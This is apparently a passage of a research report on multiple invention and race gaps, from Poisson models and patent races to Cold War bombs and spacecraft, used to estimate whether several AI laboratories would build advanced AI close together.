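| Research projects beaten by a rival, from Hagstrom's survey (New Things Under the Sun) | Length of a project | about 2.5% |
| All protein structures in a race (Hill and Stein) | Months | just under 5% |
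| New technical words introduced more than once (New Things Under the Sun) | Same calendar year | 5.6% at most |
| First structures of a protein in a race (Hill and Stein) | Months | about 7.7% |
| Patents reinvented later (New Things Under the Sun) | Ten years | 8% at most |
| Major inventions with another success or near-success (*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*) | No limit | 38% |
| Major inventions with any other plausible effort (*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*) | No limit | 55% |

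The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Potter's rate falls from 55 to 38 per cent if descriptions and failed attempts are excluded, and the number of losing teams in structural biology nearly triples if unfinished projects are included.

The time window could account for more of the difference. Hill and Stein's rivals were typically months apart, but Potter set no limit. He counts the electric telegraph as a multiple partly because Francisco Salvá Campillo proposed one in 1804, long before Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832. If a second person had a 2.5 per cent chance of reaching each idea in any given year, 38 per cent of ideas would be reached by a second person within about 19 years. A long enough window could therefore, in principle, raise the ordinary scientific rate to Potter's even if importance had no effect. But the window can't explain the whole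 difference, because several of his best cases, such as the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the electron microscope, had two makers within about a year.

The remaining difference, and probably the largest, is that people could see in advance that many of Potter's inventions would be valuable. There is good evidence that this attracts rivals, though some of it is weaker than it looks. In Hill and Stein's data, structures that were in a race averaged 26 citations over the next five years, and the rest averaged 17. But those citations came after the race, and two teams announcing the same result might have drawn attention to it. The comparison group also includes follow-up work that was never likely to be cited much.

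To get round this, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted citations from what scientists knew at the time, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Teams raced to solve more than 10 per cent of the proteins with the highest predicted importance, and less than 6 per cent of those with the lowest. In an experiment, Hill and Stein also varied how important hypothetical projects seemed, and researchers in several fields expected more competition for those that seemed more important.

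The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is modest. The rate less than doubles from the least exciting proteins to the most exciting, whereas 2.5 and 38 per cent differ fifteenfold. This may be partly because the prediction captured only about 18 per cent of the variation in papers' citation ranks, and a noisy measure of importance makes any real slope look flatter. Proteins also differ from one another in importance much less than an average paper differs from the telephone.

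The most popular proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median ones, which suggests a far steeper slope. However, those submissions include later work on structures that had already been solved, so the chance of a race may not rise nearly as much. Clancy finds the same pattern in Hagstrom's survey and in patents. Heavily cited scientists in the survey were more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival, even after accounting for how many papers they had written, and valuable patents are more likely than others to block a later application.

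Importance therefore probably accounts for much of Potter's high rate. But nobody has measured how the rate changes with importance all the way from ordinary research to inventions on the scale of the light bulb, so the size of the effect is still partly a guess.

### How long an idea would wait

If ideas have a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, only 12 per cent would still be unfound after 20 years. Clancy makes the same calculation for ordinary ideas, using survey rates of 2 or 3 per cent for the risk that a rival publishes first and assuming that a project takes one year. At 3 per cent a year, 54 per cent of ideas would still be unfound after 20 years, and at 2 per cent, 67 per cent would be. If projects take two years, the same survey rates imply a smaller yearly risk, and 74 to 82 per cent of ideas would still be unfound.

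Clancy chose the 10 per cent figure as an illustration and did not measure it, but it doesn't seem too high. In Hill and Stein's data, more than 10 per cent of the most promising proteins had a rival that finished within months of the first.

An average can also mislead, because ideas differ so much in how likely they are to be found. Imagine that nine ideas in ten are obscure, with a 1 per cent chance of discovery each year, and the tenth is prominent, with a 15 per cent chance. The average is 2.4 per cent, and if every idea had that chance, about 62 per cent would be unfound after 20 years. In the mixed group, 74 per cent would be unfound, including about 82 per cent of the obscure ideas but only 4 per cent of the prominent ones. Clancy also warns that an idea's chance of discovery may not stay constant. It could rise as neighbouring discoveries make the idea easier to reach, or fall as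 researchers move on to other topics.

Cold War mathematics offers a rough test of how often separate groups make the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades, yet each side often failed to rediscover what the other knew. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told The New York Times in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. But Clancy notes that when contact resumed, the total output of mathematics and the citations it received changed little. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have already found them.

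### The rate for advanced AI

Human-level AI is such a visible and widely sought goal that the rates of multiple invention for average papers and patents are poor guides to it. The best starting point is Potter's 38 per cent, from his count of successes and near-successes, which seems to hold reasonably well across fields and over time. Potter found similar rates for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions, and no clear trend in multiples overall between 1800 and 1970, although the share with several successes may have fallen in the twentieth century.

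The 38 per cent figure is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a second developer eventually reaches the goal. It averages sought-after inventions with accidental ones, and it leaves out both people who learned from the winner's product and rivals who quit when they heard the news. If half of Potter's list was sought after, as guessed earlier, a fairer figure would be about two thirds. Direct evidence of how many developers are close to the goal should count for more than either number.

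The main reasons for a lower figure are that Potter's rate includes second makers who came decades after the first, and that many of his inventors needed only a workshop, while very few organisations may be able to afford the decisive AI system.

If the decisive step is an idea that looks minor beforehand, the rate for ordinary papers is a better guide. At 2 or 3 per cent a year, the median wait for somebody else to find it would be between 23 and 34 years. A field with as many researchers as AI might find it much sooner, and the wait would matter only if the developer kept the idea secret.

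## Chance, ripe conditions and shared information

Whether Potter's 38 per cent applies to a few very large AI laboratories depends on why inventions have more than one inventor. One explanation is chance, since if enough people are trying, two of them will sometimes hit on the same thing. Another is that conditions become ripe, and something nearly impossible for everybody becomes feasible for everybody at about the same time. A third is shared information, since people who read the same journals tend to try the same things. These explanations can all be true at once, but a small group of rivals that stopped publishing would change some of these conditions and not others.

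### Discovery as a lottery

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model of the part that chance plays. Imagine a large stock of potential discoveries and a large number of scientists, each with a small chance of making any one of them. Nobody's success affects anybody else's. If *m* is the average number of times that people make each potential discovery, the chance that exactly *k* people make a particular one is

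*P*(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare and independent events.

The chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−*m*), and the chance that exactly one person does is *m* × e^(−*m*). Whatever is left over is the chance of a multiple. Historians see only the discoveries that somebody made, so the share of multiples among those is

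(1 − e^(−*m*) − *m*e^(−*m*)) / (1 − e^(−*m*))

An *m* of 0.9 reproduces Potter's rate for major inventions, and an *m* of 0.06 gives about 3 per cent, close to the rate for ordinary papers.

| Makers per potential discovery | *m* = 0.06 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 41% |
| One | 6% | 37% |
| Two | 0.2% | 16% |
| Three or more | under 0.01% | 6% |
| Multiples as a share of discoveries that somebody made | 3% | 38% |

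With *m* at 0.9, multiples are common, yet 41 per cent of potential discoveries are never made. In this model, a world that misses that many could still produce the long list of multiples that persuaded Ogburn and Thomas that inventions are inevitable. The misses leave no record, so a historian who counts only successes will overestimate how likely success was.

The size of the missing group is very hard to estimate because its members never enter the historical record. Suppose we start with 1,000 potential discoveries with an *m* of 0.9 and add another 1,000 that nobody has any chance of making. The share that nobody makes rises from 41 to 70 per cent, but the record stays the same.

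For advanced AI, the missing group matters mainly for forecasting whether a developer will succeed by a given date, and much less for forecasts about the runner-up.

### Do the lists fit the model?

A list of multiples leaves out discoveries with only one discoverer, but it can still be used to estimate *m*. If the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two equals *m*/3. A list with 100 discoveries by two discoverers and 30 by three would imply an *m* of 0.9.

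In *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that he tested the model in 1978 on the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. It predicted almost all the variation in how many people made each discovery. The following year he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance, genius and the ripeness of the time as explanations. Chance was the best explanation, followed by ripeness.

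In a later paper he estimated that over one third of potential discoveries are never made. This implies an *m* of no more than about 1.1, and so a multiple rate of at most 45 per cent among discoveries that are made. Potter used a completely different method, and his figure of 38 per cent is within that limit.

The agreement may be partly luck. Simonton also concluded that the lists could be missing a great many multiples, especially those with few makers. If a list had included only half of the discoveries with two makers and all of those with three, an apparent *m* of 0.9 would correspond to a true *m* of 0.45, and only 21 per cent of discoveries would be multiples.

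Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different distribution in 1983. They argued that because scientists communicate, each time somebody makes a discovery, others become less likely to make it again, an effect statisticians call negative contagion. Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion in the data was so small that the two models made virtually the same predictions. It was also slightly positive in his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's, while Brannigan and Wanner's theory required it to be negative.

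A slightly positive result could mean that one discovery encourages another. It would also appear if some discoveries were more sought after than others, because the popular ones would then have more discoverers than we would expect if all discoveries had the same average.

Li and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that the number of makers follows a power law, in which discoveries with many makers are rare but much more common than under a Poisson distribution. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, for example, discoveries with four makers are an eighth as common as those with two, and those with eight are an eighth as common as those with four. Under a Poisson distribution with an *m* of 0.9, these ratios are about 1 in 15 and about 1 in 2,560.

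Their database holds some 40 million papers, but the evidence about multiples comes from far fewer. They selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a high disruption score, and grouped those that shared the same most-cited reference. The curve for these papers is based on 624 multiples that a language model identified. The three researchers found the same long tail in Merton's 264 cases, in a list by Simonton that had grown to 1,434, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

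The citation evidence is the weakest of the four. A few famous papers attract enormous numbers of citations, so they will be the most-cited reference of unusually many later papers, whether or not those papers made the same discovery. The long tail could therefore come from how scientists cite. The protein data avoid this problem because a multiple there means that teams worked out structures of similar proteins. For all four sets, Li and colleagues drew Poisson and power-law curves but reported no formal test of which fits better.

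Simonton and Li et al. drew opposite conclusions from Merton's list, but both may be right about the part they emphasised. Discoveries with two or three discoverers are by far the most common, so a curve that fits these well will account for nearly all the variation, even if it badly misfits the rare discoveries with six or seven.

Stainless steel is a rare case, with seven independent discoverers. If every invention had an *m* of 0.9, only about one successful invention in 14,000 would have seven or more makers. Potter's list has about 190 inventions, so even one such case is strong evidence that *m* varies a great deal between inventions. A single average is therefore a poor guide to any particular invention, and a forecast for advanced AI needs its own estimate of how many developers are likely to succeed.

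### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories each have an even chance of building advanced AI within some period, and that they succeed or fail independently. There are 32 equally likely combinations of success and failure. In one of these nobody succeeds, in five exactly one laboratory does, and in the remaining 26 at least two do. If at least one laboratory succeeds, the chance that another does too is therefore 26 in 31, or about 84 per cent.

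The figure of 84 per cent is more than twice Potter's rate because it assumes that each laboratory has an even chance of success, which raises the average number of successes to 2.5. The small number of laboratories makes little difference. Thirty teams with a 3 per cent chance each would average 0.9 successes, and the same calculation gives 38 per cent. Five laboratories with an 18 per cent chance each would also average 0.9 successes, and the result is 35 per cent.

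Past rates can therefore apply to a field with only five competitors, as long as the competitors' chances of success add up to about as much as they did for earlier inventions. We should expect a higher rate than Potter's if most of the leading laboratories will probably succeed, and roughly his rate or a lower one if each is unlikely to.

Chances of 50 per cent are more plausible over ten years than over one, but a longer period also makes the 84 per cent figure less informative about how close the race would be.

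### When the time is ripe

The laboratories' chances are probably not independent. Merton pointed out that scientists who have never met respond to much the same influences. For AI, one such influence might be cheaper computing or a training method that nobody has found yet, and either could help every laboratory at once.

Suppose, then, that the time is either ripe or not, with equal probability. If it is ripe, each of the five laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of success, and if it isn't, each has 10 per cent. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 50 per cent, as before, but the results are different:

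| Chance that… | Independent laboratories | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| no laboratory succeeds | 3% | 30% |
| all five succeed | 3% | 30% |
| another succeeds, given one success | 84% | 77% |

The 77 per cent is an average of the chances in two situations. If the time is ripe, another laboratory is almost certain to succeed. If it isn't, the winner succeeded by luck, and the chance of another success is only about 20 per cent.

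The first success is also evidence that the time was ripe. It raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 71 per cent, because some laboratory nearly always succeeds in a ripe period, while usually none does in an unripe one. A developer that finishes first should therefore become more confident that its rivals are close, unless it knows that its success depended on something they lack.

Problems in mathematics can become ripe through what Whitty calls "unlocking" ideas, which make a stubborn problem approachable for anyone who knows them. Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians completed separate proofs in 1896. In 2005 three mathematicians made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers after nearly twenty years of stalemate, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently used it to go further.

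In another case, Bartel van der Waerden posed a conjecture in 1926 about a quantity called the permanent, and Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman both proved it around 1980. Other mathematicians had proved a weaker result about twenty years earlier, and both men used the same inequality from the 1930s. If each had found his proof at a random time in those 54 years, the chance of their finishing within a year of each other would have been about 4 per cent.

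Still, Whitty was looking for coincidences, and there must be many conjectures that only one person proved. Multiples also look closer together than the underlying work was, because slower rivals tend to stop when they hear of a proof. Simonton found that a chance model that allows for communication produces roughly simultaneous multiples without assuming a ripe moment. This probably explains some of the near-simultaneity in the historical record.

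A problem can also become ripe because people start to need the answer. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that others overlooked Jordan's result because it had little use until a much larger classification of groups was under way. Demand for human-level AI already exists, but a lack of knowledge, skill or equipment could still hold a laboratory back.

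### When communication breaks down

If shared information brings rivals to the same point at the same time, then cutting it off should make their work diverge. In New Things Under the Sun, Clancy describes two twentieth-century episodes that come close to testing this.

The First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from opposing sides largely stopped meeting at conferences until well after the war. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent from its prewar level.

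Scientists may have avoided citing the enemy out of hostility, so the three economists also compared the topics of papers. They translated the titles into English, reduced the words to their roots and measured the similarity of topics statistically. For each paper, they found the five closest titles from its own country, five from other countries on the same side and five from the enemy side. Before 1914, a paper was about as similar to the enemy titles as to those from its own country. From 1914, the similarity to enemy papers fell a little further each year until the war ended. The decline then stopped, but the two sides did not fully converge again.

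The war also changed research in other ways, and each government presumably had its own urgent problems for scientists to solve. The comparison with allied countries helps control for this, because they were also at war. The study measures topics rather than discoveries, so it doesn't show how many multiples the split prevented. But it suggests that fewer people on opposite sides were working on the same problem, which would lower *m*.

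The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov worked on probability in Moscow from the 1930s and trained several generations of students, among them Vladimir Arnold, who founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than expected for the size of their profession. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

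As a rough calculation, if one group produced results steadily for forty years, and a second, isolated group had a 2.5 per cent chance each year of rediscovering any given result, about 63 per cent of the results would still be unknown to the second group at the end. The real separation seems to have been less damaging, since the quantity of American mathematics and its citations changed so little once contact resumed.

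Several discoveries besides Cook's and Levin's occurred on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, who worked in American military research, anticipated Kolmogorov's measure of the complexity of information. In 1954, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the maximum flow through a network, and in 1956 Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava. Whitty finds the two network results unsurprising, given the concerns of mathematicians and industry at the time.

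Both sides could make these discoveries without reading each other's latest papers because they had inherited the same older mathematics and faced similar problems with networks and computers. Isolation seems to make multiples less likely without preventing them, and it has the largest effect where progress depends on a local school with its own methods.

### If AI laboratories stop publishing

Publication can make multiples more or less likely. Publishing a method lets rivals build on it, so they may reach the next step together. But rivals have less reason to repeat a finished result once it is published, as the drop in clashing patent applications after 2000 suggests. Secrecy would therefore leave fewer teams close to the same discovery, but any team that was close would be more likely to repeat it.

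The second effect is probably small for AI. A mathematician gains little by proving a theorem that someone else has already proved, but a company that hears of a rival's powerful system still wants its own. So if laboratories stop publishing, the main result will probably be longer gaps between their successes.

The chance that several laboratories succeed at about the same time depends partly on what they keep secret. Suppose that one laboratory has a key idea that gives it a 90 per cent chance of success, while four rivals without the idea have a 10 per cent chance each. If at least one laboratory succeeds, the chance that another also succeeds in the same period is about 34 per cent. If the first laboratory had published the idea and given all five a 90 per cent chance, another success would have been almost certain.

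This example assumes that the decisive step is a single idea and that nobody else finds it or hears about it. If progress comes from many small improvements, each laboratory will probably discover some that the others miss, and any single secret will matter less. AI researchers can also change employers, which scientists in warring countries could hardly do.

The effect of secrecy also depends on how long it lasts. Scientific topics drifted apart gradually after 1914 because both sides had started from the same literature. Laboratories that stopped publishing tomorrow would likewise still share everything already published. If one of them built advanced AI within a year or two, secrecy would have had little time to make their research diverge. After ten years, their research could have diverged a great deal, although they might still buy the same chips and compete for the same customers.

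The inventors Potter studied could often read about one another's work in patents and journals. His 38 per cent could therefore be too high for laboratories that have kept their main methods secret for years, especially as an estimate of the chance that two of them succeed within months of each other. Outsiders would also find it harder to correct the estimate, because they could no longer tell from published work which laboratories were close to success.

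## How far ahead the winner of a race finishes

Two laboratories might build advanced AI a week or ten years apart. Economists have studied such gaps mainly through patent races, in which several firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent.

### The simplest race

In the models that Glenn Loury published in 1979 and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980, a firm that pays for research gets a constant chance per unit of time of making the invention, called its hazard rate, *h*. A firm with a hazard rate of one third per year expects to need three years. After two years without success, it still expects to need three more, because nothing it has learned improves its chances. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) points out that in such models no firm can pull ahead of its rivals.

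Loury, Lee and Wilde wanted to know how much firms would spend, so their races end with the first success. To find the gap, suppose that the losers carry on as before. If *n* equal teams are racing, *n* − 1 of them are still at work when the winner finishes. Together they have a hazard rate of (*n* − 1)*h*, and the average wait for the next success is

mean gap = 1 / ((*n* − 1)*h*)

The chance that the gap is shorter than some time *t* is 1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)*ht*). The table gives the results for teams that each expect to need three years.

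| Number of teams | Mean gap | Chance of a gap under three months | Chance of a gap over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 months | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 18 months | 15% | 51% |
| 5 | 9 months | 28% | 26% |
| 10 | 4 months | 53% | 5% |

With five teams, a near-tie and a lead of more than a year are about equally likely. The winner takes about seven months on average, and the gap before the runner-up finishes is usually longer than the time the winner took. This is because, unlike in a foot race, the time a team has already spent doesn't bring it any closer to finishing.

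Assuming equal teams also makes a close finish more likely. Suppose instead that one strong team has a hazard rate of 1 a year and four weaker teams have rates of one sixth each. The total rate is unchanged, so the first success comes just as soon on average. But the strong team wins 60 per cent of the time, and then leads by an average of 18 months. The mean gap over all outcomes rises from nine months to 14.

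### When progress accumulates

Most research does build on itself. Suppose the invention takes nine steps, and each step takes a team four months on average. A team still needs three years on average, but bad luck on one step now tends to cancel good luck on another, so the teams' finishing times bunch together. With five equal teams, the winner takes about 23 months on average, and the runner-up finishes about six months later. The gap was longer than the winner's time before, but is now roughly a quarter of it.

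A late start also matters when progress accumulates. A team that begins two steps behind is about eight months behind, whereas in the constant-hazard model it would be as likely to win as the others from its first day.

If rivals can see one another's progress, some may stop. In some early models progress is certain as well as visible, so a firm that is slightly behind an identical rival knows it can't win and drops out at once. Thompson and Kuhn remark that nobody observes this in the real world. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that the result doesn't hold if the work has several stages and luck plays a part in each. A firm that is behind can then leapfrog the leader, and it will keep trying as long as the prize is large enough.

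Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that in a race of this kind, firms try hardest when they are level. Once one gets ahead, the follower eases off more than the leader, so the gap tends to widen. The evidence for this is thin. Thompson and Kuhn mention a laboratory experiment with 36 people that gave Harris and Vickers's multi-stage model limited support.

A firm that already dominates a market may have a further reason to stay ahead, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982. Suppose that a firm earns 100 a year as the only seller, and that two competing sellers would earn 40 each. If a newcomer gets the next patent, the established firm loses 60 a year and the newcomer gains 40, so the established firm should be willing to outspend the newcomer. Kenneth Arrow had argued the opposite in 1962. He reasoned that an established firm gains less than a newcomer from bringing out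 a new product quickly, because the new product partly replaces sales of its old one.

If followers drop out, the final gap is a poor measure of how close the race was. Two firms might be level for years until one has a bad few months and gives up, leaving the winner with no runner-up.

### Which assumptions fit AI laboratories

A constant hazard rate describes AI development poorly, because a laboratory's computers, staff, data and earlier AI systems all help it build the next system. The model with steps fits better. But laboratories share influences such as cheaper chips, which would reduce the winner's lead to less than six months.

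An AI developer that falls behind seems less likely to give up than a follower in the models with a single prize, because a developer that comes second still has a system it can use and sell. It also can't tell exactly how far behind it is, because it can test the systems a rival has released but not those the rival hasn't.

Laboratories are probably less equal than the five teams in the example. A richer laboratory can buy more computing power, and there is some evidence that money helps firms win races in other industries. *Cash breeds Success*, a study of American pharmaceutical patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, reports that a firm was more likely to win if it held more cash and assets before the race and its rivals held less.

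The least realistic assumption may be that the losing teams carry on as before. The first success shows that the goal is possible and may persuade investors and governments to fund a faster attempt. If the first success doubled the hazard rate of every remaining team, the mean gap with five teams would fall from nine months to four and a half.

### Gaps in real patent races

Thompson and Kuhn identified patent races from the letters that American patent examiners write to applicants. If two firms apply for overlapping inventions within 18 months of each other, the first application is normally still secret when the second arrives, and the examiner later rejects the overlapping part of the second.

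In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of sensing activity in the nervous system. Eight months later, Pacesetter applied for a patent on a device for heart implants that distinguishes near signals from far ones. Both firms got patents, but the examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims because Cardiac Pacemakers had already made them.

The time limit matters because examiners also reject applications over patents too old for the inventors to have been racing. When the founder of the camera maker GoPro tried to patent a wrist harness for a camera, the examiner rejected most of his claims because of a harness from 1980.

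Thompson and Kuhn searched about 4.2 million of these letters and concluded that 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in a race. About two thirds of the losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. But winning helped firms extend their lead on that project, since winners went on to do 14 per cent more related research than losers.

They also compared the records of the 100 firms with the most patents in races where the two applications came less than six months apart. The firms' wins and losses were about what coin tosses would produce. A lead of a few months in a single patent race is therefore weak evidence that the leader is the better firm. This is consistent with the finding that cash helps, because a much stronger firm would usually win by more than six months or have no rival left at the end.

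The second source of evidence is interferences, the patent office's old proceedings over who invented first. In *Competition, innovation and racing for priority at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, Cohen and Ishii (2006) took a random half of the cases declared between 1988 and 1994 and found enough information on 668 of them. They estimate that about 0.6 per cent of successful applications went to an interference. That is about thirty times the rate in Matt Clancy's count, partly because he counted only formal decisions and most cases settled before a hearing.

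In the 418 cases involving chemicals, drugs, computers or electronics, the two sides' filing dates were on average between ten and eleven months apart. The longest gap was almost nine years.

Filing dates are an imperfect record of who was ahead. When only one side won, it was the later filer in nearly a third of cases, usually because that side could show it had invented first or because the other side conceded. Cohen and Ishii also estimate that the largest firms in an industry waited about six months longer than others to file, which fits Arrow's argument better than Gilbert and Newbery's. The statistical support for this estimate is weak, and favouritism at the patent office could explain part of it. But if large firms do hold inventions back, a gap between two public dates could easily be half a year too long or too short.

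Both studies find about 5 per cent of biotechnology patents in a contest. Their rates for computers differ by a factor of fifty. Cohen and Ishii put the rate at 0.3 per cent, the lowest of any field, while Thompson and Kuhn put it at 15.7 per cent, the highest.

The most likely reason is cost. An interference typically cost more than $650,000 in lawyers' fees, while an examiner's rejection costs the earlier applicant nothing, so firms fought interferences only over valuable patents. A drug company may depend on a single patent, whereas a computer company owns thousands, each on a small part of a product. Computing probably has many close races for small prizes, and those are a weak precedent for a race to build human-level AI.

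Neither study can show how far apart rivals usually finish. Thompson and Kuhn defined a race as having a gap of at most 18 months, so they left out every longer gap. A late applicant could rarely start an interference more than a year after the other side's patent came out. Neither dataset includes firms that stopped work because they saw they were losing. The true average gap must therefore be longer than the average in these records.

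### Lemley and his critics

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2011) made the much bolder claim that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams working independently at or near the same time. He went through 33 famous inventions to support it.

His explanation resembles the model with steps. He argued that the thirteenth step of a long process will probably come soon after the twelfth, and that anyone who has followed the process can take it, whereas a flash of genius could strike at any time. He also pointed to favorable conditions, such as a new demand or a cheaper battery.

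The evidence is weaker than the explanation. Lemley relied heavily on Merton and on Ogburn and Thomas, whose lists can't show how common multiples are. He also cited his own finding that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But someone who made the invention five years after the patent holder, without having heard of it, would count as independent, so the figure doesn't show how far apart in time the inventions were.

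John Howells and Ron Katznelson criticized the article on IPWatchdog (2011), a website about patent law. They checked four of the 33 inventions and reported errors in all four. For instance, Lemley had quoted a historian to support the view that others were working along the same lines as James Watt, but they could not find the quotation in the book. They also disputed his claim that Edison merely found a better filament for a light bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed. They noted that a court had found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid and that the lamps lasted only a few hours.

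In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) answered that four inventions out of 33 proved little and that his critics had ignored Joseph Swan's competing bulb. He also said his claim was that the most significant inventions were often cases of "sequential improvement or simultaneous invention". That is much easier to defend than "almost all", since nearly every invention improves on something. A reader commenting on the reply asked whether "simultaneous" meant within an hour, a year or a century.

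The critics seem right about Sawyer and Man, whose light bulb burned for a few hours, which isn't long enough for serious use. But Lemley seems right about Swan, because his bulb was a real rival to Edison's.

Howells and Katznelson overstated the opposite case when they called interference counts the definitive evidence that simultaneous invention is very rare. Thompson and Kuhn found races at many times the rate those counts suggest. Brian Potter's figure of 38 per cent for major inventions is a better estimate than either side's.

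Even if Lemley were right about how often inventions have several makers, his cases would not show that those makers finished close together. He lists the steamboat, with eight inventors, as a classic example, but Robert Fulton patented his steamboat decades after some of the others had claimed theirs.

### Bombs, missiles and spacecraft

Most patent races are much smaller than the effort to build advanced AI. The closest precedents in cost and importance are probably the weapons and space programmes of the Cold War, whose dates are well known.

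| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Test of a staged fusion bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Full-range flight of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
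| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

The median gap is 15 months and the average is 23. The length of each gap depends on how the achievement is defined, and some gaps change a lot with the definition.

In a staged fusion bomb, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb in August 1953, with fusion fuel in layers around a fission core. If that simpler bomb counts, the gap between the American and Soviet tests shrinks from 37 months to nine. The American device of 1952, however, was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet Union dropped its staged bomb from an aircraft in 1955. The United States did not test a staged bomb that way until May 1956, although it already had fusion bombs that its aircraft could carry.

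The order in the missile race also depends on which milestone is used. The dummy warhead on the Soviet missile broke up on its way down in August 1957, so the test showed that the rocket worked but not that it could deliver a weapon. The United States had missiles ready for use slightly earlier. It put its first Atlas missiles on alert in the autumn of 1959, and the Soviet Union took its R-7 into service in January 1960.

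The four months between the first Soviet and American satellites were partly due to a decision in Washington. In September 1956 Wernher von Braun's team at the US Army launched a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had been live. But the government had given the job to a Navy project, whose first attempt blew up on the launch pad in December 1957. Von Braun's team got permission to launch a satellite only after Sputnik, and launched one 84 days after getting it. Sputnik's success made the American one come sooner, as in the example where rivals' hazard rates doubled.

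Bostrom printed a longer table in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, covering about ten countries and adding satellite navigation and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. It gives only the year of each event, and some of its choices differ from those above. For example, Bostrom dated the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, and both Soviet and American human spaceflight to 1961, since Alan Shepard flew briefly into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin's orbit. These choices shorten some gaps but don't change his conclusion that leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead.

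The two extra technologies had less consistent histories. The United States deployed missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union did so about five years later. Russia completed its satellite navigation system within about two years of the American one, but let it decay and did not fully restore it until 2011. The gap in satellite navigation was therefore about two years if a rival only has to complete a system, or about seventeen if it also has to maintain it.

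### What espionage saved

The Soviet fission programme got more help from its rival's work than any other project in the table. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a few weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information about the design. The two sources did not know of each other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

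Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, insisted on copying the American bomb because it was known to work. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was very similar in design to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Uranium was so scarce that the hundred or so tonnes of uranium compounds that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 may alone have saved a year.

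The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme between one and two years, so without it the gap would have been five or six years. The Soviet designers' own bomb, tested in September 1951, gives a rough check on this. It was about half the weight of their copy of the American design and nearly twice as powerful. They might have finished it sooner if they had worked on nothing else, but without the American design they would have made more mistakes.

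The Soviet lag hardly changed during the last stage, from reactor to bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and the two countries' first bomb tests were also four years apart. The Soviet Union got from reactor to bomb as quickly as the United States had, even though the war had devastated it. Espionage seems to have done more to keep the Soviet Union from falling further behind than to help it catch up.

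Fuchs's information was less useful for the fusion bomb. He knew about an early approach that American designers later abandoned, and British police arrested him in early 1950, about a year before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the staged design.

Stealing a finished AI model would help a rival more than Fuchs's drawings helped the Soviet Union. The Soviets needed four years to turn the drawings into a bomb, but a rival with enough suitable computers could run a stolen model almost at once. Theft could reduce a lag of a year or more to a few weeks, though the rival would still need the skill to build the next model.

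### How much five cases can show

Five gaps are too few to estimate the average precisely. If they were independent draws from the constant-hazard model, an observed average of 23 months would be compatible with a true average of about one to five years.

The Soviet leads in missiles, satellites and human spaceflight are also largely one lead rather than three independent ones. The Soviet rocket that first flew the full distance as a missile also launched Sputnik, and a version of it launched Gagarin.

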